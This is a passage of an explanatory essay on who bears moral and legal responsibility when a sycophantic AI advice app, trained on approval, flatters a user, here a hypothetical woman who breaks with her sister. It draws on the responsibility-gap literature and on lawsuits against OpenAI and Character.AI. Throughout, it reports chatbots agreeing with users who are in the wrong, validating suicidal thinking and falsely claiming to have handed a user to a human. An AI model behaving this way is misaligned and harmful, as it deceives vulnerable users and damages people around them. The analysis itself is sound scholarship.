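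In the experiment with warning labels, people who knew that the assistant was sycophantic were just as susceptible to it, so it would be unfair to blame Lena for failing to make herself feel less sure. She could still have taken precautions, such as waiting a week before she blocked the number or talking to a relative who knew them both. Consulting one other person is not much to ask before breaking with a sister. For a smaller decision, it would be fair to object that the relative could have flattered her too, or that people reasonably stop after one opinion if they take it to be impartial.

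In Variant D, Lena had asked for support rather than a verdict, so she had less reason to treat the app's answer as an impartial judgment, and her excuse is weaker.

### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming the developer does not make Lena less to blame, although people often speak as if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. She knows the same things and has the same control in variants A and B, so she is equally to blame in both, even though the developer is more to blame in variant B, where it measured the tendency and kept it. Similarly, a killer is no less guilty because a client hired him. Zimmerman made the general point in 1985 that a person's responsibility does not shrink simply because others are responsible too.

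Other people's actions can affect Lena's blame only by changing her own position, such as what she knew, how hard it was to do better, or how much her act contributed to the harm. Compensation follows different rules because a loss has a definite size, and courts may divide it by comparing the parties' faults.

Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, goes further and argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions that cause another person's free action can be fully, though not solely, blameworthy for it. This would apply to a deployer that set out to turn users against their families to make the users rely on its app. It fits the developer in variant B less well, because that developer intended only that users should return. The developer is still seriously to blame for misleading Lena and for disregarding what might follow.

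The picture of a fixed sum may owe some of its appeal to a separate intuition about who is entitled to blame whom. If the developer in variant B told Lena that she should have checked with somebody else, most people would find this outrageous, and might conclude that she had done nothing wrong. But *Manipulation Arguments and the Standing to Blame* discusses how someone can lack the standing to blame a person who is in fact blameworthy. The developer lacks the standing to blame Lena for trusting the answer because it profited from her trust. Her sister can make the same criticism, and it may be justified.

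### Harm to herself and harm to her sister

Lena's decision harmed both her and another person, and her excuse doesn't apply equally well to both harms. She hardly deserves moral blame for her own loss, because she was risking her own happiness, though a friend might say she was careless with something she valued. Even if she was careless, she still has a legitimate complaint against whoever misled her, since swindling a gullible person is at least as wrong as swindling a wary one.

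Lena's sister had not chosen to take any risk. She had apologised twice, and she had no say in which adviser Lena consulted or what Lena told it. People may reasonably invest their own savings on the strength of one tip, but they need better evidence before they risk someone else's. Similarly, a single flattering answer might have been enough for Lena to act on if she alone stood to lose, but too little to justify a year of silence towards her sister.

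The length of that silence also matters. Blocking a number takes a second, and on the evening of the quarrel Lena was hurt and had a confident verdict in front of her, so she deserves a good deal of understanding for that decision. But over the following months she had many chances to reconsider without an app telling her what to do. Her excuse weakens as the months pass, unless she kept returning to the app and it kept assuring her that she was right. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable advice makes people less willing to take responsibility, but this unwillingness does not make them less responsible.

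If Lena learns how readily the app agrees with people, she no longer has an excuse for staying silent. She may also owe her sister an apology for the past year, even if she was not much to blame for it, because her sister was hurt and only Lena can make amends.

### Children and people in crisis

We have assumed so far that Lena is an ordinary adult, for whom flattery is at most a partial excuse. Strawson observed that when we exempt people from responsibility, we stop arguing with them and resenting them, and treat them as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Lena would have good reason to object if her sister exempted her altogether and took that attitude towards her because of one conversation with an app.

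A nine-year-old who stopped speaking to her sister on a chatbot's advice would be less responsible than an adult who did the same. She might know that her sister was sad, but she could not be expected to judge the advice or to see that it was based on only part of the story. Adults would explain this to her rather than blame her for the whole break. A fifteen-year-old falls between the two, and may be responsible for an unkind message but not for a year's estrangement.

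An adult in a crisis may be temporarily exempt from responsibility, and Fischer and Ravizza's test gives a rough way to tell. If Lena had been so depressed that even news of her sister's illness would not have moved her, the way she made decisions no longer responded to reasons, and the app's flattery would add little to the exemption she already had. If she was merely exhausted and upset, she could still respond to reasons, though with more difficulty, so her excuse is stronger than an ordinary user's but still partial. An assistant can also deepen the crisis itself, as when some users develop delusions over long conversations. The user may then be exempt partly because of what the assistant told her, which makes her less blameworthy and the company more so. When she recovers, the exemption ends, and her sister can reasonably hope that she will call.

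## Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer and user

Lena has a partial excuse for not speaking to her sister for a year. This doesn't tell us how much blame the companies behind the app deserve, because less blame for her doesn't have to mean more for them. We have to judge each company by what it did, controlled and knew.

### Why the division is hard

Many people contributed to the reply Lena read. Raters slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, a researcher at the developer chose the penalty weight, and a manager approved the release. Someone at the deployer wrote the standing instructions, and Lena typed a one-sided message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how hard it is to trace a harm back to a particular agent when people and machines share a task and affect one another.

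In variants A and B, none of these people told the model to agree. Optimisation turned a 60 to 40 preference among raters into a model that agreed 86% of the time. If a conventional program flattered its users, someone would have written the line of code that caused it.

The harm is also hard to see in any one conversation. The more realistic app from the earlier calculation says "you were right" to 51% of people who were in the wrong, compared with 20% for an impartial adviser. Suppose the app said this to Lena when she was in the wrong, and that everyone the adviser wrongly reassures would get the same answer from the app. Then 20 of every 51 people the app wrongly reassures would have heard the same thing from the adviser, so there is about a 39% chance that the app's bias made no difference to Lena's reply, and she can't find out whether it did.

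Among 100,000 users, the app leads to 8,000 more wrong decisions than the impartial adviser if, as in that calculation, half the users were in the right and all of them follow the advice. The effect is clear in the total, but few of the people who made wrong decisions could prove that the bias was the cause.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a learning machine causes. To be responsible for a machine's behaviour, a person must have enough control over it, which requires knowing what it will do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that explains how the machine behaves. Candles need no written manual because everyone knows what they do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer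 is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had been adjusting its own settings since it began operating. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. Since society will not give up such machines, it has to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

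The argument applies only partly to Lena's model. The lift learns while it works, so the manufacturer cannot inspect the result first. In the usual form of approval training, the developer collects reactions, trains a new version and then decides whether to release it. Matthias rightly says that nobody can tell from a neural network's internal numbers what it has learned, but he accepts that people can study its behaviour with test inputs. A developer could give its model 100 quarrels in which the user was plainly wrong. An impartial adviser would side with about 20 of these users and the app with about 51, a difference far too big to be chance.

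Matthias dismisses statistics of this sort because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not rule out an error. That may be a fair point about one executive's wait, but the fault in Lena's model is the rate itself. Its developer can be to blame for releasing a model that reassures half the people who are in the wrong, even if the developer could not have predicted what it would say to Lena. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of their dangers.

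### Replies to Matthias

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts responses to responsibility gaps into those that doubt the gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that find them worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* doubts outright that they exist. Kiener (2025) also rejects the idea of a gap and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, thinks we need not be too concerned about gaps when they do occur. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome.

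Kiener's description fits Lena's case best, since the developer, the deployer and Lena can all be partly to blame. Königs's attitude is reasonable towards the mistakes that even an impartial adviser would make, but much less reasonable towards the 8,000 additional wrong decisions, which a developer could have prevented. A responsibility gap might be welcome when a doctor has to choose between two patients and will wrong somebody either way, but a developer deciding whether to keep a flattering model is not forced to wrong anybody.

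Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four things that can be missing:

- **Culpability:** someone who is to blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people who can explain to one another what they did and why.
- **Public accountability:** public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens.
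- **Active responsibility:** people who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and who are able and motivated to fulfil it.

Matthias writes mainly about culpability, but in variant A the lack of active responsibility may matter more. Everyone at the developer may have done their own job well without anyone thinking it was their job to check for flattery.

Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, argue that when a chatbot acts as a counsellor, the user feels that someone understands her and cares, but no single person or organisation stands behind the advice as a human counsellor would. The underlying model does not remember yesterday's bad advice, so it cannot meaningfully promise to do better. Engineers, product designers, service providers and regulators each control only part of the system, and all of them can point to the system's complexity to play down their own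 share of responsibility. Bertina and Shakeri call this "mutual deflection".

Bertina and Shakeri, who work at an AI company, make a conceptual argument and say that much of it still needs empirical testing. They are right that nobody controls the exact reply a user receives, but a developer can control how often its model sides with people who are wrong. Their argument is more convincing about accountability than about blame. Lena has nobody to ask for an explanation, whereas a client who got bad advice from a human counsellor could go back and ask the counsellor.

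A company could partly close this gap by promising to answer for its app's advice. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying that they do. Such a promise could plausibly commit the company to explaining and repairing harm, but it could not make the company guilty of something it had not done, because blame depends on past conduct.

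### Many hands and the nearest human

Large organisations made it hard to identify who was responsible for a harm long before machine learning. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, following Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1980 about the many officials who contribute to a government's decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the newer example of a self-driving car, whose behaviour may depend on the person in the driving seat, the manufacturer, several software companies, the agencies that set standards and regulate traffic, and data from other drivers. Users' clicks can affect an assistant's behaviour in a similar way to the other drivers' data. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Helen Nissenbaum on the danger that responsibility becomes so diffuse that it loses its force.

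Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that distributing responsibility does not weaken it. Developers, institutions, users and whole societies influence what a model produces in different ways, and each is responsible for its own kind of influence. The same reasoning applies to a company whose employees each know only part of what it is doing. Someone with authority arranged the work so that nobody had to put the parts together, and that person can be held responsible for the arrangement.

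Sometimes responsibility falls on one person instead of being shared. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

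Lena is the human nearest to the app's failure. Unlike a pilot, she had no training in supervising the system and no duty to supervise it, and she was also one of the people it harmed. It is fair to tell her that she should have talked to a relative before breaking with her sister, but unfair to stop there without asking why the app agreed with her. A small deployer can be blamed in a similar way, because its name is on the app and few users will have heard of the developer.

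In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) investigated whom people hold responsible. They interviewed 34 people about 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one to the same message. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot supplied a list of doubtful academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six participants held the user responsible in a scenario about excessive flattery, and one of them said that users "just blindly trust" the model.

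Perhaps people blame the company for behaviour that looks designed, the model for behaviour that looks like a malfunction, and the user for behaviour they think a sensible person would see through. If so, they will tend to blame developers too little for flattery that comes from approval training, because it doesn't look designed.

The study was small, its participants were mostly young, and they judged conversations they had not taken part in. They also saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, which Lena did not. The category "company" covered both developers and deployers, so the results don't show how people would divide responsibility between the two. People's judgements about blame may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues conclude that accountability should rest with human organisations.

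### Grounds for assigning shares

Five considerations bear on how much responsibility a party has:

- **Causal contribution:** did its actions make the harm more likely?
- **Control:** could it change the relevant setting, such as the training signals or the standing instructions?
- **Knowledge:** did it know about the tendency, or could it easily have found out?
- **Benefit:** did it gain from the practice?
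- **Capacity to prevent:** could it stop the same thing from happening again, and at what cost?

Control and knowledge matter most for blame. Benefiting doesn't by itself make a party blameworthy, since an investor may profit from flattery without having heard of it, but it can reveal a motive and make it fairer to ask that party to pay for repairs. Someone who can prevent harm has a forward-looking responsibility to do so, even if they have done nothing wrong, just as a stranger who is the only person near a drowning child has a duty to help.

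These grounds often apply to different parties. The raters helped to cause the model's tendency to agree, but they did not know how their choices would affect training and could not set the penalty weight, so they deserve hardly any blame. A deployer can quickly rewrite its instructions but may not know that they need rewriting. The developer may know this but have no access to the deployer's settings. When one party knows about a problem and another can fix it, the first should at least tell the second.

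The hardest conflict concerns prevention. In Lena's case, a phone call to a relative might have prevented the harm with far less effort than retraining a model. Assigning responsibility for each harm to whoever could most easily have prevented it would put nearly all of it on users. But 100,000 users would each have to make that call, whereas the developer has to correct the model only once. Flattery also makes people feel less need for a second opinion, so the users who most need to make the call are the least likely to do so.

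Forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent further harm, doesn't depend on blame. A developer that honestly did not know about the tendency therefore can't use its lack of fault as a reason not to act. A company can also have a duty to correct its model whether or not it was at fault, so the worry that a correction could look like a confession is a bad reason to hesitate.

### The four variants

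The table applies these grounds to Lena's case under three assumptions: the deployer in variant B does not know what the developer measured, the deployer in variant C keeps its instruction secret, and the companies in variant D know no more than those in variant A. Each entry is a judgment about one party, so the entries in a row are not shares of a fixed total.

| Variant | Developer's blame | Deployer's blame | Lena's blame | Who should prevent further harm |
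|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the developer does not know | Moderate: it controlled the training and could have tested for a well-known problem | Slight: it sold advice without trying the model on quarrels | Partial: she took the answer for an impartial one, but knew she had told only her own side | Mainly the developer, by testing and correcting the model |
| B: the developer measured the tendency and kept it | Serious: it had knowledge and control, and acted for gain | Slight, or none if the developer assured it that the model was balanced | As in A: she knew and could do no more | The developer, which should also tell its deployers |
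| C: the deployer tells the model to side with users | Slight: it supplied a model that follows such instructions; more if it knew and did nothing | Serious if it expects to mislead users for money; less if it sincerely thinks they need an ally | As in A | The deployer, by changing the instruction |
| D: Lena asks for support and no verdict | Slight to moderate: its model gave a verdict she had declined | Slight: it did not check how the app handles such requests | More than in A: she had less reason to treat the answer as impartial | Both companies, by making sure that support does not turn into a verdict |

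The developer in variant A would have been less to blame before researchers documented sycophancy. In the main case, Lena asked an open question, which counts in her favour. Germani and Spitale argue that a user who tells a model to "demonstrate" a conclusion and then presents the result as objective remains responsible for framing the task that way. In variant D, Lena would be doing something similar if she showed her family the app's reply as an independent opinion.

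Lena's sister bears no responsibility for the app's answer in any variant. She can ask Lena to apologise and the companies to change their practice, and neither Lena nor the companies can refuse by blaming the other.

### Deployers who cannot see, and models without a deployer

A deployer that licenses a model inherits whatever tendencies the training gave it, usually without access to the training data or the developer's test results. This lack of access is only a limited excuse, because the deployer can test the model's behavior without knowing how the training worked. If the model sides with about half of all users who are in the wrong, for example, the deployer can discover this with the same 100 test quarrels that the developer could have used.

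A tendency that affects only a few users is much harder to find. Suppose the model flatters only the 2% of users who reward it, as in the earlier example. If the deployer reads 100 conversations chosen at random, there is a 13% chance that none involve these users. Even if one or two do, the deployer could reasonably conclude that the model hardly flatters anyone. In that case most of the responsibility stays with the developer, which chose the training signal that produced the targeting.

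Matthias's point about manuals suggests how a developer could pass on some of this responsibility. If the developer tells deployers how often the model sides with people who are in the wrong, and for which users, they can decide whether the model is fit to give advice. A deployer that goes ahead anyway takes on a larger share of the responsibility. If the developer says nothing, the deployer lacks the information it needs to control the product.

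Sometimes there is no deployer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them. Suppose Lena runs such a model on her own computer and asks it about her sister. Lange argues that duties fall on whoever exercises the relevant control, but leaves open who would owe them in such a case.

A developer that releases a model's weights is still responsible for the training it chose and for what it decided to tell people about the results. It can't monitor the model or withdraw every copy after release, which is a reason to test more carefully beforehand. By contrast, OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT‑4o within days because the model ran on its own servers.

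When Lena runs the model on her own computer, she gains control over its standing instructions, and she is to blame if she tells it to take her side and then forgets that she did. But she doesn't learn how often the model agrees with people who are wrong just by running it, so her excuse is otherwise much the same. Roles can also change. Someone who retrains the model on new data becomes a developer for that change, and if Lena set it up as an adviser for her relatives, she would be their deployer.

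### "The model did it" and "the terms of use warned you"

Companies can shift responsibility in several ways, the simplest of which is to blame the model. Klenk (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that people readily treat AI systems as collaborators whose judgments they can defer to, which can hide who is responsible. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that responsibility remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use such systems.

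That conclusion holds whether or not a model could ever be responsible for anything. A man who gives his dog a biscuit whenever it growls at a visitor can't excuse himself by blaming the dog, because even if the dog is also to blame, he trained it to growl. Likewise, the developer chose what to reward and is still responsible for that choice, even though the model produced the reply.

An appeal to the terms of use is stronger, because a good warning can shift responsibility to the person warned, such as a driver who knows that her medicine causes drowsiness. But Lena's sister never agreed to any terms, and "AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning about flattery. It implies that errors could favour either side, whereas this app's errors mostly favour whoever is asking. Even a specific warning may not be enough, since the warning labels in the experiment did not make people less susceptible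 to sycophancy.

The terms may also conflict with the rest of the product. Lange argues that a developer can take on a duty to act for users by how it designs an assistant, even if the contract denies that duty. Bertina and Shakeri complain that companies use therapeutic language to attract customers, then rely on disclaimers when harm occurs. Disclaimers do affect how people assign blame. One of Shi and colleagues' participants said that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". But a company that specifically warns users about flattery shows that it knows about the problem, which makes it harder to plead ignorance.

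### "Users voted for it with their clicks"

A developer that trains on thumbs-up clicks may say that users rewarded agreement and got what they chose. This is the strongest of the three arguments, because its factual basis can be true. Matthias notes that the maker of a learning machine hands over part of its control to the environment in which the machine learns, which includes its users. Approval training on clicks really does make users part of the cause. (It makes no difference where the developer used only paid raters, as in the worked example.)

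Users can't reply that one click is too small to matter. Suppose a developer uses the same starting model and penalty weight as in the worked example, and trains on the reactions of a million users, 60% of whom favour the agreeing answer. If one of that 60% had favoured doubt instead, the model's probability of agreeing would fall by about five in a million. This is negligible in a single conversation, but if the trained model advises a million people, that one reaction adds about five agreeing replies.

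The argument fails because users did not know what they were choosing and had little control over the result. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, not that she wants the assistant to side with people who are in the wrong, and she may not know that her click is used for training. The developer decides how to interpret the click and how much it will change the model. In the worked example, the same preference among raters raised agreement to 86% or only to 14%, depending on the penalty weight. An election official who could turn the same genuine ballots into either result would be responsible for the outcome.

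The argument also treats all users as one person. Lena could click only after she had read her reply, so her click can't have caused it. Other people's clicks did, and hers may help to mislead someone else. Most people click long before they know how the advice turned out. Those who stop using the app in disgust no longer click, and Lena's sister never could.

Some users bear a small share of the responsibility. A person who knows that her clicks train the model and rewards it for flattering people is like a house buyer who gives five stars to a surveyor she knows passes every roof. She helps mislead the next buyer, though the surveyor is far more to blame.

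## How courts and statutes divide responsibility

In a claim for damages, courts decide who has to pay for a loss, and they can divide the payment among several parties. They do not usually decide who deserves moral blame. Regulators decide whether a company broke a rule, and may fine it even if no injured person sues. Most lawsuits over agreeable chatbots are still at an early stage, so their accounts of what companies knew and wanted are allegations, except where a judge or jury has accepted them.

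### What an injured person has to prove

Many of the private suits are in California, where a person harmed by a product can usually sue for negligence, which depends on how the company behaved, or under strict liability. Because strict liability depends on the condition of the product, the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. The table gives the usual rules and applies each to Lena.

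| Legal question | Usual rule in California | Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweigh the benefits | People do not expect an advice app to side with half of those who are in the wrong |
| Failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a danger that was known or knowable at the time | "AI can make mistakes" did not tell her that the mistakes favour whoever is asking |
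| Negligence | The company owed the person reasonable care and did not take it | In variant A the developer never tested for a well-known problem; in variant B it tested and kept the result |
| Causation | The defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm | A doubting answer would probably have kept her in touch with her sister |
| Comparative fault | The court reduces the damages by the injured person's share of the fault | She told only her own side and consulted nobody else |

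Under strict liability, a design can be defective regardless of what its maker intended, so variants A and B differ less legally than morally. The word "knowable" also makes ignorance a weaker excuse for a developer that never investigated.

Causation would be harder for Lena to prove. A civil claimant normally has to show that her account is more likely than not, and a defect is not normally a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In the earlier comparison with an impartial adviser, 31 of every 51 wrong reassurances, or about 61%, would not have happened without the app's bias. But Lena must also show that a different reply would have changed what she did. If the chance of that is 70%, the probability that the bias caused the break is only about 43%, and she loses. She would need a chance of more than about 82%. A real court would want evidence about Lena herself,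 such as messages showing that she was wavering, and would be wary of a case based on averages.

Suppose she wins a negligence claim anyway. The jury values her therapy bills at $10,000 and her distress at $40,000, and assigns 40% of the fault to her, 45% to the developer and 15% to the deployer. These percentages have to add up to 100, unlike degrees of moral blame. She can recover $30,000. Under California law, she can collect the remaining $6,000 of her therapy bills from either company, but each company pays only its own share for distress, which is $18,000 for the developer and $6,000 for the deployer. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, she loses its $6,000 share for distress.

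Lena's claim would probably fail before a jury discussed percentages of fault. American courts compensate physical injury much more readily than distress, and they seldom compensate an adult for a broken relationship. Her sister, who never used the app, would also have to show that the companies owed her a duty of care. OpenAI is contesting a similar point in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

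Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can argue that others were at fault.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. It lists humanlike expressions of empathy, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", responses that prolonged conversations, and a memory that stored personal details. It also alleges that the model drew Adam away from his family.

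The Raines' most specific claim is that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's guidelines on self-harm to increase engagement. They say that the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, when new ones required it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". They also argue that a safer design was plainly feasible, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ever ending a conversation.

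If that is right, the case resembles variant C more than variant A, with the developer itself writing the instruction. But the passage the Raines quote also includes instructions to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal leaves a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A court applying the risk-benefit test would have to compare the two designs. Evidence that the company chose the new design to increase engagement would not by itself show that it was more dangerous.

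To support their allegation of sycophancy, the Raines cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it began releasing on 24 April 2025, nearly two weeks after Adam died, so the admission does not establish that the version he used had the same fault. Other evidence might show that it did, including his chat logs and the studies that found sycophancy in earlier assistants.

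The Raines have also sued up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors, who they say helped rush the model's release. Suing them is one legal response to the problem of many hands, though the Raines will have to show what each one did.

### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

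OpenAI also argued that Adam's own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product at least partly caused any harm. TechSpot reports that the company relied on terms of service under which users must not ask for advice about self-harm or treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. It also cited a rule that users under 18 need a parent's consent, according to an NBC News report reposted as 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

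In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can at most reduce the damages, as comparative fault. A company can forbid a use and still expect it, just as a ladder maker prints "do not stand on the top step" because people stand there. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide, which is good evidence that it expected them, so misuse looks weak as a complete defence.

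Their son's own fault could still reduce what the Raines recover, because courts can count the fault of a person who has died against the family's claim. But California courts compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience. The denial of causation is a more serious defence, because the chatbot's repeated advice to seek help and his history of suicidal thoughts both bear on whether a different design would have changed the outcome. The Raines reply that the same chatbot went on to validate his plans.

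The misuse defence would be very weak against Lena because she used an advice app to get advice. The developer could cite the clause about relying on a single source, but that would only support the argument that she was partly at fault for not asking anyone else.

No court has yet resolved these disputes. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge was assigned. By late 2026 the families were in court in San Francisco but did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

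### The suits of November 2025 and the Character.AI cases

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven of the grouped cases against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, or their families. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. In their petition to group the cases, the lawyers allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing or adequate warnings, and that its sycophancy was part of a design that fostered dependency. They repeat the Raines' list of features almost word for word.

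Five of the eight cases in the petition, counting the Raines' suit, are wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thinking and falsely told him it was handing him over to a human, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports. The second allegation resembles the app's false report that it had sent Lena's message. A false statement of fact is easier to prove than excessive agreement, and a jury can see why it is wrong without a theory of manipulation.

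The most important early ruling came in a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had close ties to the company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

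The distinction between design and ideas could decide a legal claim about flattery. If Lena complained that the sentence "you were right" was false, she would be challenging an idea. She would have a better argument if she complained that the app tells almost everyone they were right, which is a design feature that a developer can measure.

Judge Conway also refused to dismiss the claims against Google and the founders. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers worked on the case, considers the decision on the founders especially important. It may expose other executives to liability if they are personally involved in a harmful product. But a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then give her a remedy, so Conway did not find that Character.AI had harmed anyone.

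In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlement leaves open whether the design was defective and how a jury would have divided the fault.

### Suits by states and the federal inquiry

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states had coordinated. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. They present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.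 They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

Friendliness is relevant to such a case because, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains, an agreeable chatbot earns people's confidence, so its answers carry more weight with them when they are vulnerable. Arizona challenges the design as well as the marketing, while Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act. These are all allegations, and OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, as the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

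Suits by states avoid some of the difficulties Lena would face. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers generally does not have to prove that the deception changed a particular person's life. It can rely on the overall pattern, such as the 8,000 extra wrong decisions among 100,000 users in the earlier example. But the state has to identify something misleading that the company said or left out. It would have a stronger case if Lena's deployer advertised "honest, balanced advice" than if it marketed the app only as a companion.

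The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

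The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Lena could have avoided some of the harm by phoning a relative, though she could not see how readily the app agreed with people. Showing substantial injury would be harder, because the FTC's policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

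Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers could be liable even if nobody planned the harm, and the law would protect people who never agreed to any terms of use, such as Lena's sister. It is doubtful that the clause would help her, because the app only talked to Lena, who then acted herself. The clause would fit better if an assistant with access to Lena's accounts had blocked her sister without being asked. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

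### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers companies that sell such systems and companies that use them, but it applies only when several conditions are all met. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

**"Purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".** The Act also covers subliminal techniques, but Lena could read every word of her app's reply. "Purposefully" seems to require that someone intended the manipulation or deception, which would excuse the developer in variant A. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025), which do not bind courts, interpret the word more broadly to cover techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine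 their autonomy. They also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its maker intending it to, for example because such techniques succeed in training on human feedback, as can happen when approval training goes wrong.

The Act's ban covers techniques used "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so the distortion need not be anyone's aim. Under the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, a company need not intend the significant harm either. The recitals do make allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. A developer's own reward signal is not an outside factor, and researchers had documented sycophancy well before the ban began to apply.

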